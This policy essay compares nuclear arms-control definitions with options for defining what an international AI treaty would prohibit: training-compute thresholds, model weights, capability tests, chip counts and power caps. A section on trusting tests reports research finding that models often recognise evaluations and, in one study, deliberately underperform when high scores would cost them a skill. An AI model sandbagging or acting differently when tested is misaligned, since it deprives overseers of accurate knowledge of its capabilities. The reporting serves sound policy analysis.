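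The CTBT allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Rusten suggests that the nuclear powers could meanwhile agree to place neutron detectors at their test sites to show whether an experiment had gone supercritical. She also wants experts from the three countries to discuss how each interprets its own moratorium, so the shared understanding of zero may be less secure than the official accounts imply.

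Zero still seems a better limit than 500 tonnes. A 500-tonne limit would have been easier to monitor, but it would have allowed useful tests and revived the 1980s dispute over measurement for every explosion near the limit.

### What counts as a training run

Banning all training runs would end machine learning, so a narrower ban needs both a numerical threshold and a definition of a training run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Parameters are chiefly the model's weights, and gradient-based methods are the usual way of adjusting them. Because the definition also covers other methods, a developer cannot escape the ban by switching to one of them. The definition excludes anything that leaves the weights unchanged, such as running a finished model for longer on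 a problem or having a thousand copies work together.

The definition goes on to list examples, some of them less simple than they look:

- *Pre-training* can include reinforcement learning if that comes before any adaptation to a particular task or field. Since the draft allows ten times as much computation for pre-training as for later stages, developers would have a reason to call as much of their work pre-training as they could.
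- *Fine-tuning* continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as legal documents or model answers.
- *Reinforcement learning* can spend much of its computation on producing the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same operation as ordinary use. The definition probably includes these attempts, as part of a process that optimises the weights, but it does not say so.
- *Large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters* are hunts for good settings, such as how strongly to adjust the weights at each step. The developer trains many trial models and compares them. Sixty trials of 2 × 10^22 FLOP come to 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the main limit if the search is one run and far below it if each trial is separate. Because the draft lists the search itself as an example of a training run, the first reading looks right.
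- *Iterative self-play or curriculum training* covers models that improve by competing with copies of themselves or by working through progressively harder tasks.

The draft also defines how to count operations. Training with lower-precision numbers makes each operation less demanding, and a developer might claim that such operations should count for less. The draft uses either the raw total or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so lower precision does not reduce the count.

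Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP per run. Otherwise a company could resume pre-training a half-trained model and claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from improving them much.

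### Adding up successive runs

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then carries out three post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 each. The total is

9 × 10^23 + 3 × (9 × 10^22) = 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP

Together, the four runs use 17% more compute than the main limit of 10^24 FLOP. But Article IV of the draft forbids "any training run" above that limit and "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, with no rule for adding runs together. On a literal reading, all four are lawful because each is below the limit that applies to it. Any number of further post-training runs below 10^23 FLOP would also be lawful.

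Inspectors could still limit total compute, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, and either side could refuse the third run because of the first two. (An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, treated thirty days of silence from the monitoring agency as consent.) But any such limit is at the inspectors' discretion, and they have no say over smaller runs. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each need no approval but total 1.08 × 10^23, more than the post-training limit. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do them all in about seven months at 40% of full speed. Article IV does not ban splitting up runs to evade the rules, although Article V bans splitting up chip clusters to do so.

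Existing AI laws avoid this problem by applying their thresholds to a model's total training computation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the cumulative computation spent on training, which its preamble says includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's frontier AI law of 2025 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under both laws, the example would total 1.17 × 10^24, although their thresholds are much higher, at 10^25 and 10^26 respectively, and trigger duties of care and disclosure instead of a ban.

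A change of developer complicates the count. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If a second company had carried out the three later runs, its total would be 30%, just under the threshold. A fourth run of the same size would bring the total to 40%, which would exceed the threshold if regulators add the runs together.

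Nuclear negotiators also had to write a rule of this kind. The 1990 protocol to the threshold treaty treats explosions as a single test, and adds their yields together, if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. That works because explosions are brief and happen in one place. A training run may last for months, and a developer can save the weights, stop, and resume in another building the following year. An AI agreement would do better to add up all the computation used to produce a model's weights, including the training of any earlier models they came from. Models that had already passed 10^24 would then need a separate lifetime allowance for further training. This would be a small amendment to MIRI's text. Without it, the ceiling limits the computation in each training run but not the total a developer can put into a model over successive runs.

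### What an outsider can see

The greatest difference between the two events is the physical evidence that a nuclear explosion produces. It shakes the ground, and it may also send sound through air or water and release radioactive particles. The Vienna organisation monitors all of these at 307 certified facilities, and a state can contribute to the evidence without its rival's permission. The disputes over Soviet yields and over Lop Nur, China's former test site, concerned signals that had been detected but were hard to interpret.

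A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so satellite pictures and electricity bills would look much the same. An outsider might know that a building held a thousand H100s, enough to reach the draft's limit in about a month of training, but not how much of that month's work was training. If three-quarters of it served customers, the run would be well below the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways to monitor the chips' use through the hardware itself.

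A large training run takes weeks, so an inspector who is already on site can stop it, whereas a nuclear explosion is over before anyone can object. The draft therefore relies on advance notice and requires the code and data to be handed over before the run begins. This means regulating preparations, which the CTBT's negotiators refused to do, and it requires far more intrusive access than any test ban has had. An undetected training run would also give a state the finished model, while a secret nuclear test provides measurements that may help it build a better bomb. If the ban covered only the run, the state could keep the model's weights.

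## Defining the object by model weights or by capability

A ban on possession would close that gap. A treaty could forbid states to hold certain weights, whoever trained them, or it could forbid any model that can do certain things. Both definitions are more closely tied to the danger than a count of arithmetic operations is. The United States has twice tried to control access to advanced models, with a general rule on weights in January 2025 and an order naming two models in June 2026, but neither control is still in force.

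### Weights as a thing to possess

A file of model weights is the closest AI equivalent of a bomb because a company can store it securely, hand it over or have it stolen, and whoever holds it can use it without further help from the people who trained it. The NPT's verbs (receive, transfer, manufacture, acquire) would still make sense if a drafter replaced "nuclear explosive device" with "the weights of" some class of model.

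Unlike fissile material, model weights can be copied exactly. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, the IAEA could compare the uranium the country had enriched with the uranium it still held. If a state deleted a forbidden model, inspectors would have no material to measure and no way to establish that the state hadn't kept another copy. A stored file gives off no radiation, and an encrypted one looks like any other encrypted data. However, a hidden copy of a large model is of little use without chips to run it on, and inspectors can look for chips.

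Deciding whether two files are the same model is also hard. Engineers usually identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing the last decimal place of a single weight produces a different hash but leaves the model's behavior effectively unchanged. Rounding the weights to save memory (quantization) also changes the hash, as does a little fine-tuning. A state could therefore evade a treaty that listed forbidden files by hash within minutes. The treaty would have to cover everything derived from a listed model, and inspectors would have to trace each file's origins, which its owner would have good reason to hide.

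Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. A possession ban that covered models anyone can already download would put thousands of people in breach on its first day, so any workable definition has to exclude those models.

### The American entry for weights

The most careful legal definition of weights so far appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the parameters of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The count included later training such as fine-tuning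 but not the collection and curation of data. The rule also stated that fine-tuned and quantized copies were still covered, at least for models made abroad with American technology.

Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Officials would presume approval for 18 destinations, nearly all of them American allies, and presume denial everywhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this strictness by arguing that weights spread easily. A terrorist group that obtained one copy might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and after a single leak, further copying would be difficult to stop. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards. The rule put no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model over the internet, because they never receive the weights.

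Published weights were exempt, and they could also raise the threshold for closed models. The entry did not cover a closed model if it was trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, closed American models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled, even if they were well above the original threshold of 10^26. Developers could also train published weights further without bringing them under control, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

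Exempting models weaker than the best freely available one is sensible for an export rule, since nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than a free one. In a treaty it would be a serious flaw, because any party, or any company outside the treaty, could shrink the prohibited object by publishing a powerful model, and the prohibition would be weakest just after the most dangerous release.

No exporter ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, noted that the rule would remain legally in effect until the department formally repealed it. The repeal came on 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's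 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts chips and remote access to them, and its summary lists no new control on weights.

In between, the government controlled two models by name. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The department lifted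 the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

A product name is about as clear as a definition can be, and nobody disputed which models the order covered. But a name does not cover the next model, and developers choose their own product names. The order was also much broader than the 2025 rule, because it treated use of a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export even though no file left the company.

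American constitutional law may constrain any successor. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. Courts might therefore block a president from carrying out a signed treaty against publishing certain weights, a problem that did not arise with plutonium.

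Both American controls had to identify the dangerous files by something other than the weights themselves, one using a count of operations and the other a name. This seems unavoidable, because people cannot tell that a model is dangerous by looking at a list of a trillion numbers. A ban on weights therefore always needs a second definition, and the natural candidate is what the model can do.

### Three definitions of capability

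MIRI would have liked its treaty to limit capability directly. Article II defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with cognitive performance so far beyond the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is broader than the description at the front of the same report, which requires an AI to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. For example, an AI that is brilliant at biology but mediocre at law might still be able to kill everyone.

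The definition names exactly what Scher and colleagues fear, but the only conclusive test would be for a system to succeed. Whether a system "could" succeed also depends on things outside it, such as how many computers it controls and how well hospitals and armies respond, so the same weights might meet the definition in a badly defended world but not in a better defended one. Few people would argue that any model of late 2026 meets it, so Washington and Beijing could probably agree on today's models, but they would have no way to agree on which later model was the first to qualify. The name would not help, because Washington uses "super intelligence" broadly, even in its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts access to "SI semiconductors".

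Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that combines autonomy (the ability to pursue goals with little supervision), generality (breadth across kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). A chess program has only intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but can do just one thing. Aguirre worries about the combination because a system with all three properties could replace people instead of helping them.

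These properties are much easier to observe than an ability to end humanity, and a rough test would take an afternoon. But they come in degrees, and someone has to decide how much of each is too much. The leading models of late 2026 are plainly general, reach expert level in many fields, and work unaided for long stretches. On a fairly natural reading they already have all three properties, so a ban in these terms would cover products that very many people use at work. A stricter reading that required a system to operate on its own for months would exclude them.

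*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) would prohibit chiefly a runaway to superintelligence and would manage existing general systems, with all their "gray areas, nuance, and complexity". Aguirre wants definitions of prohibited development to be as crisp as possible. By that standard, the three properties are better suited to a regulator deciding how closely to supervise a product than to a treaty forbidding one.

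AI companies use narrower thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for what they will do as models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The strongest models of late 2026 have passed the first level, and there is a good case that they have reached the second.

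A government could use thresholds like these, since they describe particular feats that an examiner can set up and watch. But they rely on vague terms, such as "hardened" and "many" systems. A company can decide for itself what these terms mean, whereas two rival states would each interpret them in their own favour. The self-improvement threshold has a different weakness. One of its tests for "Critical" is whether models help OpenAI produce a new generation in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. The result depends on the whole company, including its staff and chips, so an inspector who had only the weights could not check it.

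The June order also raised the question of whether a treaty should judge a model with its safeguards on or off. Fable 5 had safeguards against some cyber uses, and the government was concerned that users might get around them. If a treaty judged models with their safeguards on, a state could keep a forbidden ability behind a filter and switch the filter off at will. Judging models without safeguards would be safer, but the treaty would then treat a well-guarded commercial model and an unguarded military one as the same object.

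### Testing before the run is finished

The main objection to all capability definitions is timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that people learn what an AI can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late. Published scaling laws predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next word will fall with more training, provided that algorithms and data stay the same. But nobody has a dependable way to predict from that error whether a model will be able to do something like design a pathogen.

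The usual reply is to test models during training. Developers routinely save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. Under Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, the treaty's technical body may ask for checkpoints from any run above 10^22 FLOP, and it can order a pause if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". If an inspector tested a run of 10^24 FLOP at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the last version tested would never be more than 10^23 FLOP behind the latest one.

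This weakens the objection considerably, because very few abilities need to come as a complete surprise, but it doesn't remove the objection entirely. A checkpoint from pre-training is a poor assistant, so tests on it will miss abilities that a short period of post-training would bring out, unless an inspector does some of that post-training first. And if a checkpoint has the forbidden ability, the forbidden weights already exist on a computer in the country that the treaty is supposed to restrain.

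An agreement would therefore need to stop a run well before the ability it actually forbids. The condition is roughly this:

ability that triggers a pause + growth before the next test + what the tests miss < forbidden ability

More frequent testing shrinks the growth term but doesn't solve the problem of what the tests miss, which nobody can measure directly. MIRI's draft doesn't define what counts as worrisome, so inspectors would have to judge this whole margin themselves.

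### How far to trust a test

Test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which seven models attacked simulated networks, including one that took 32 steps to overcome. Raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains, only the money for more tokens. An inspector who stopped at 10 million tokens would have noticeably underestimated what an attacker with a larger budget could do with the same model.

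Better methods, like bigger budgets, can make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. People keep inventing such techniques after a model is released, so a model that was below a capability threshold in January may be above it by June with the same weights.

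Models can also often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well leading models could distinguish records of evaluations from records of ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if shown one record of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit.

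A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a capability ban only if the model then does worse on purpose. Apollo Research, a London firm that tests AI systems for deception, showed in December 2024 that this can happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document before taking an arithmetic test. It got 99% right when the document gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when the document said that scores above 50% would lead developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. Apollo designed the test to give the model a reason to score badly, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But a treaty that halted or deleted models for passing a test would give them much the same reason.

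Nearly all these errors make a model look less capable than it is. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that it didn't succeed this time, with this budget and these tools. A government that wants to keep a model also has a reason to test it lazily, so its rival would want to run the tests itself, with the safeguards off and for as long as it liked. That would mean giving the rival's experts close access to one of the country's most valuable files. Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff add that tests often transfer badly to real conditions and leave out what happens when models interact with the wider world. Capability tests can therefore help show that a state has broken an agreement, but they are poor evidence that it has complied.

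### A presumption in place of proof

MIRI's draft treaty bans a capability, artificial superintelligence, but does not require proof that a training run was meant to create it. Under Article II, training that the technical body has not authorised and that violates the limits in Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser has to show only that the run took place, that it exceeded the limit on operations and that the technical body had not authorised it.

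Domestic law often presumes intent from quantity. Under Singapore's drug law, courts presume that anyone with more than two grams of pure heroin is trafficking, unless the accused proves otherwise. Eldon Greenberg proposed a similar approach for the NPT, in which a suspected state would supply the civilian explanation for risky nuclear work. Article II of MIRI's draft makes no provision for such a rebuttal, so a hospital that trained an unapproved model of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to read X-rays would count as seeking superintelligence. The hospital would have to explain its purpose before training, since Article IV allows the technical body to exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other safe uses, even above the main limit.

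That presumption is defensible if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, because a state secretly building a superintelligence would claim that the work was for medicine. It also avoids the kind of dispute over purpose that the word "manufacture" has caused since 1968. But the charge is the gravest in the treaty, and the text does not make clear how small an offence can trigger it. A run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP needs approval but is well below the ceiling. A university that forgot to ask for approval would break a rule in Article IV, but it is unclear whether it would violate one of the "limits". Elsewhere the draft is more lenient. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, but may be allowed to resume it later. It would be better to connect the two provisions, so that the presumption lapses when a state promptly reports the run, stops it and hands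 over the checkpoints.

The presumption does not apply to a developer who stays within the limits. Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means", so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would still be illegal, as would one built up through a series of permitted runs. But in those cases the accuser would have to prove what the model could do, using the tests described above. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous models will fall within the limits unless the parties keep lowering the FLOP threshold.

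## Counting the material: the IAEA significant quantity and its AI counterparts

Plutonium is far easier to measure than a model's capabilities. The IAEA works without a definition of "device" by keeping accounts of plutonium and uranium. An AI inspectorate could try the same with chips, clusters of chips, or the electricity that data centres use.

### How much material matters

The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT calls for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but doesn't define "timely" or "significant quantities". According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for both in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The IAEA still uses these numbers.

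In its 2022 Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is considered highly enriched when the share is 20% or more.

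| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts for a device | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these inside used reactor fuel | same amounts | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

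The times in the third column assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The detection goals, which the IAEA listed in the glossary's 2001 edition, are the longest times a diversion should go unnoticed, and they determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors have to watch for a state that takes a significant quantity all at once and for one that takes it a little at a time.

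A significant quantity is a unit for detecting missing material, and it does not limit how much a state may own. Japan has tonnes of plutonium but still complies with the treaty, because it declares the material and inspectors can check that none is missing.

### Eighty kilograms in doubt

Checking is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium. The material is spread through tanks and pipes, so operators have to estimate how much there is from samples and volumes. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%:

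8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg, and 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

These figures are realistic. *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern* reports that Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate seven tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, while WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, says about nine. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy in a reprocessing plant's books at 0.5 to 1% of the material that passes through the plant.

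Eighty kilograms in doubt does not mean that 80 kilograms are missing, but it makes a real theft very hard to see. The 2001 glossary describes a high probability of detection as 90%, and usually allows a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, which honest measurements would exceed in about one year out of three, the annual accounts could meet both standards only for a loss of about

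(1.64 + 1.28) × 80 kg ≈ 234 kg

That is 29 significant quantities. The plant would have to measure its yearly flow to within about 0.03% to detect the loss of one. Inspectors therefore draw up balances more than once a year and supplement them with cameras and seals. Cochran still concluded that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection.

### Ten significant quantities in Iran

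The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Taking the enrichment as the full 60%:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235, and 264.5 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Iran also had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%. That stock contained more uranium-235, about 301 kg, but counts as only four significant quantities because it needs much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The unit therefore accounts only crudely for how close a material is to use in a weapon. For example, a further 184 kg enriched up to 20% counts as one and a half significant quantities if it is classed as highly enriched, and as half of one if it falls just short of 20%.

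Later reports repeat the June 2025 figures. A year on, the IAEA wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts". On 13 November 2026 it reported that it still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By then the last proper count was 17 months old, well past the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, of which it had reminded Iran in July 2025.

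In June 2025 Iran held ten significant quantities of nuclear material but, as far as anyone knows, none of the nuclear weapons it had promised to forgo. Other governments could use the count to estimate how many bombs Iran might be able to build and roughly how soon, but not to tell whether it had decided to build any.

A state can also have material that nobody has counted. In the 1990s, after the IAEA discovered undeclared material at undeclared sites in some member states, it began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access for this purpose, but a state has to accept it separately. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

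### Whether the figures are too high

Critics have long argued that a state could make a weapon with much less than a significant quantity. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the IAEA to cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The US Department of Energy uses a plutonium figure half the IAEA's, as Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If the critics are right, inspectors might meet their goal even if a state had diverted enough material for a bomb.

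Cochran also thinks the detection goals are too slow. The IAEA estimates that a state could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but it gives its inspectors a month to detect a diversion. Even detection within days would leave diplomats too little time to stop the state.

The IAEA defends the figure mostly through the wording of its glossary. A significant quantity allows for the material that a state would unavoidably lose in processing, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity is a planning figure and was never meant as the minimum for a bomb. That explains why the number is higher than the bare minimum, but not why it has stayed the same for almost fifty years. Moore gives a more convincing reason, which is that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspections about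 twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of funds.

The critics seem to have the better technical case, though a lower figure would have made little difference in Iran. Inspectors there knew of more than ten significant quantities and then lost access to all of them.

### Sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues give AI inspectors a similar unit by limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips). Like the significant quantity, this number is the level at which inspectors become concerned, not a cap on ownership.

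Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, sixteen H100s at full use perform

16 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP a day

At full speed, the cluster would therefore need about 7 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which a training run requires approval, and about 730 days to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24. At a more typical 40% of full speed, it would need about 18 days and five years. The cluster limit helps enforce the ceiling, since few people would spend years on one forbidden run. It hardly helps enforce the approval threshold, because a university could pass 10^22 within a few weeks on a cluster that no inspector has any reason to visit.

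For a cluster of any size, the time to reach the ceiling at full use is roughly

days ≈ 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

If AI inspectors copied the IAEA's one-month goal and considered only the ceiling, they would need to find hidden clusters of about 390 H100s, worth about $12 million at 2025 prices. MIRI's limit is about 24 times stricter, which makes sense partly because clusters can work together. Twenty-five groups of 16 chips could train a single model over the internet, somewhat inefficiently, without any one building containing enough chips to attract attention. This is much like removing plutonium a little at a time. A low limit also leaves some margin in case algorithms improve.

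Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a chip provides a rate of work, so its total output depends on how long it runs. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a chip that has finished one training run can start another. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The IAEA monitored Iran's production of centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear agreement until Iran ended that access in 2021, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct the full record. If AI inspectors lost track of a thousand H100s for a year and then recovered every one, they still wouldn't know what the chips had done during that year. At 40% of full speed, the chips could have completed twelve training runs at the ceiling.

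### Chips as the reward

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would control who can buy chips. An International AI Agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The agreement would be built gradually from existing export controls. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. They would then record each change of owner and conduct random audits, and later add security features to the chips.

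Under Belfield's agreement, chips are both what governments control and the reward for good behaviour. That gives states a strong reason to join, because they need chips for ordinary business as well as frontier training. It also means the agreement has no prohibited object of its own. A state with a certified regime could import as many chips as it could afford, and the rules that the agency certifies would determine what it could do with them.

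The AI chip supply chain makes such a scheme more plausible than it would be for most technologies. Belfield reports that each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But an import ban puts less pressure on a country that can make its own. China already makes chips, though they are not as good as NVIDIA's best, so the agreement would put the least pressure on the state that matters most to the United States.

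### Capping gigawatts

A simpler idea is to limit electricity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The post argues that the next stage of AI progress, in which AI systems improve themselves, depends on adding a very large amount of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more, to serve their own people.

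The post proposes verification modelled on the IAEA's, with declared sites, accounts of processors and memory, and on-site inspections. Large data centres are easier to find than enrichment plants because satellites can see the buildings and their heat. This seems right for the largest sites. The IAEA can lose track of an enrichment plant in a tunnel at Isfahan, but a gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and all of it ends up as heat.

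A cap on gigawatts can slow the growth of the largest developers, but it cannot enforce a training ceiling anywhere near MIRI's 10^24 FLOP. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would reach MIRI's ceiling in about an hour. The cap also cannot reveal small clusters, since sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than a fast street charger for electric cars.

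A cap on power also allows more computation as chips improve. Belfield expected the largest training run possible in 2030 to use a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents on 5 gigawatts. That is at least four million per gigawatt, nearly six times the number of actual H100s a gigawatt can power. If the cap covered only new buildings, a company could replace the chips in its old ones and keep adding computing power without breaking the agreement. The chip accounts in the Continuations proposal would reveal this, but preventing it would also require a limit on chips.

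### Chips compared with fissile material

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so an honest registry could in principle be exact. A reprocessing plant's accounts are never exact, partly because the material in its pipes has to be estimated. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, whereas plutonium stays usable for many generations. A state that lost its supply of new chips would gradually fall behind, even if it had hidden some.

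Small errors in a large stock matter as much for chips as for plutonium. If a country had a million H100-equivalents and its registry failed to account for 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a training run at MIRI's ceiling in three days at 40% of full speed. Scher and colleagues propose looking for such chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Verifiers would also have to establish how many chips each country had at the start, after years in which companies could buy them without telling anyone.

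The larger difference is civilian use. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, and the IAEA describes Iran as the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have produced it, so a stock of ten significant quantities is alarming. A gigawatt data centre has over 40,000 times as many chips as MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, but its operator might use them only to answer customers' questions, so a large chip count is not suspicious by itself.

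The meaning of the AI unit also changes as chips improve, while eight kilograms of plutonium poses the same threat now as in 1977. Sixteen H100s fill two servers. If chip speed doubled every two years, one chip would match them after eight years, and inspectors would be looking for something that fits inside a desktop computer. The parties could then raise the limit, which would let unmonitored clusters reach the ceiling sooner, or keep it and register desktop computers that contain such a chip.

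## Limiting visible features: thresholds and counting rules for ships, missiles and bombers

Inspectors can count chips, but twentieth-century arms negotiators usually feared something they could not count or measure from outside, such as the fighting power of a fleet or the number of warheads inside a missile. They limited a visible feature instead, such as the size of a ship or the range of a missile. Some of these limits were simple thresholds, and others were counting rules, which assign a fixed number to each observable item regardless of what it actually carries.

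### Tons and inches

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty to stop a race in battleships. They had no agreed way to measure a navy's strength, but a large hull and the width of a gun barrel are hard to hide. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits displacement (the ship's weight, measured without fuel) and gun calibre.

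| Type of ship | Largest ship | Largest gun | Total tonnage for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches | 135,000 each for the US and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
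| Other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | No limit |

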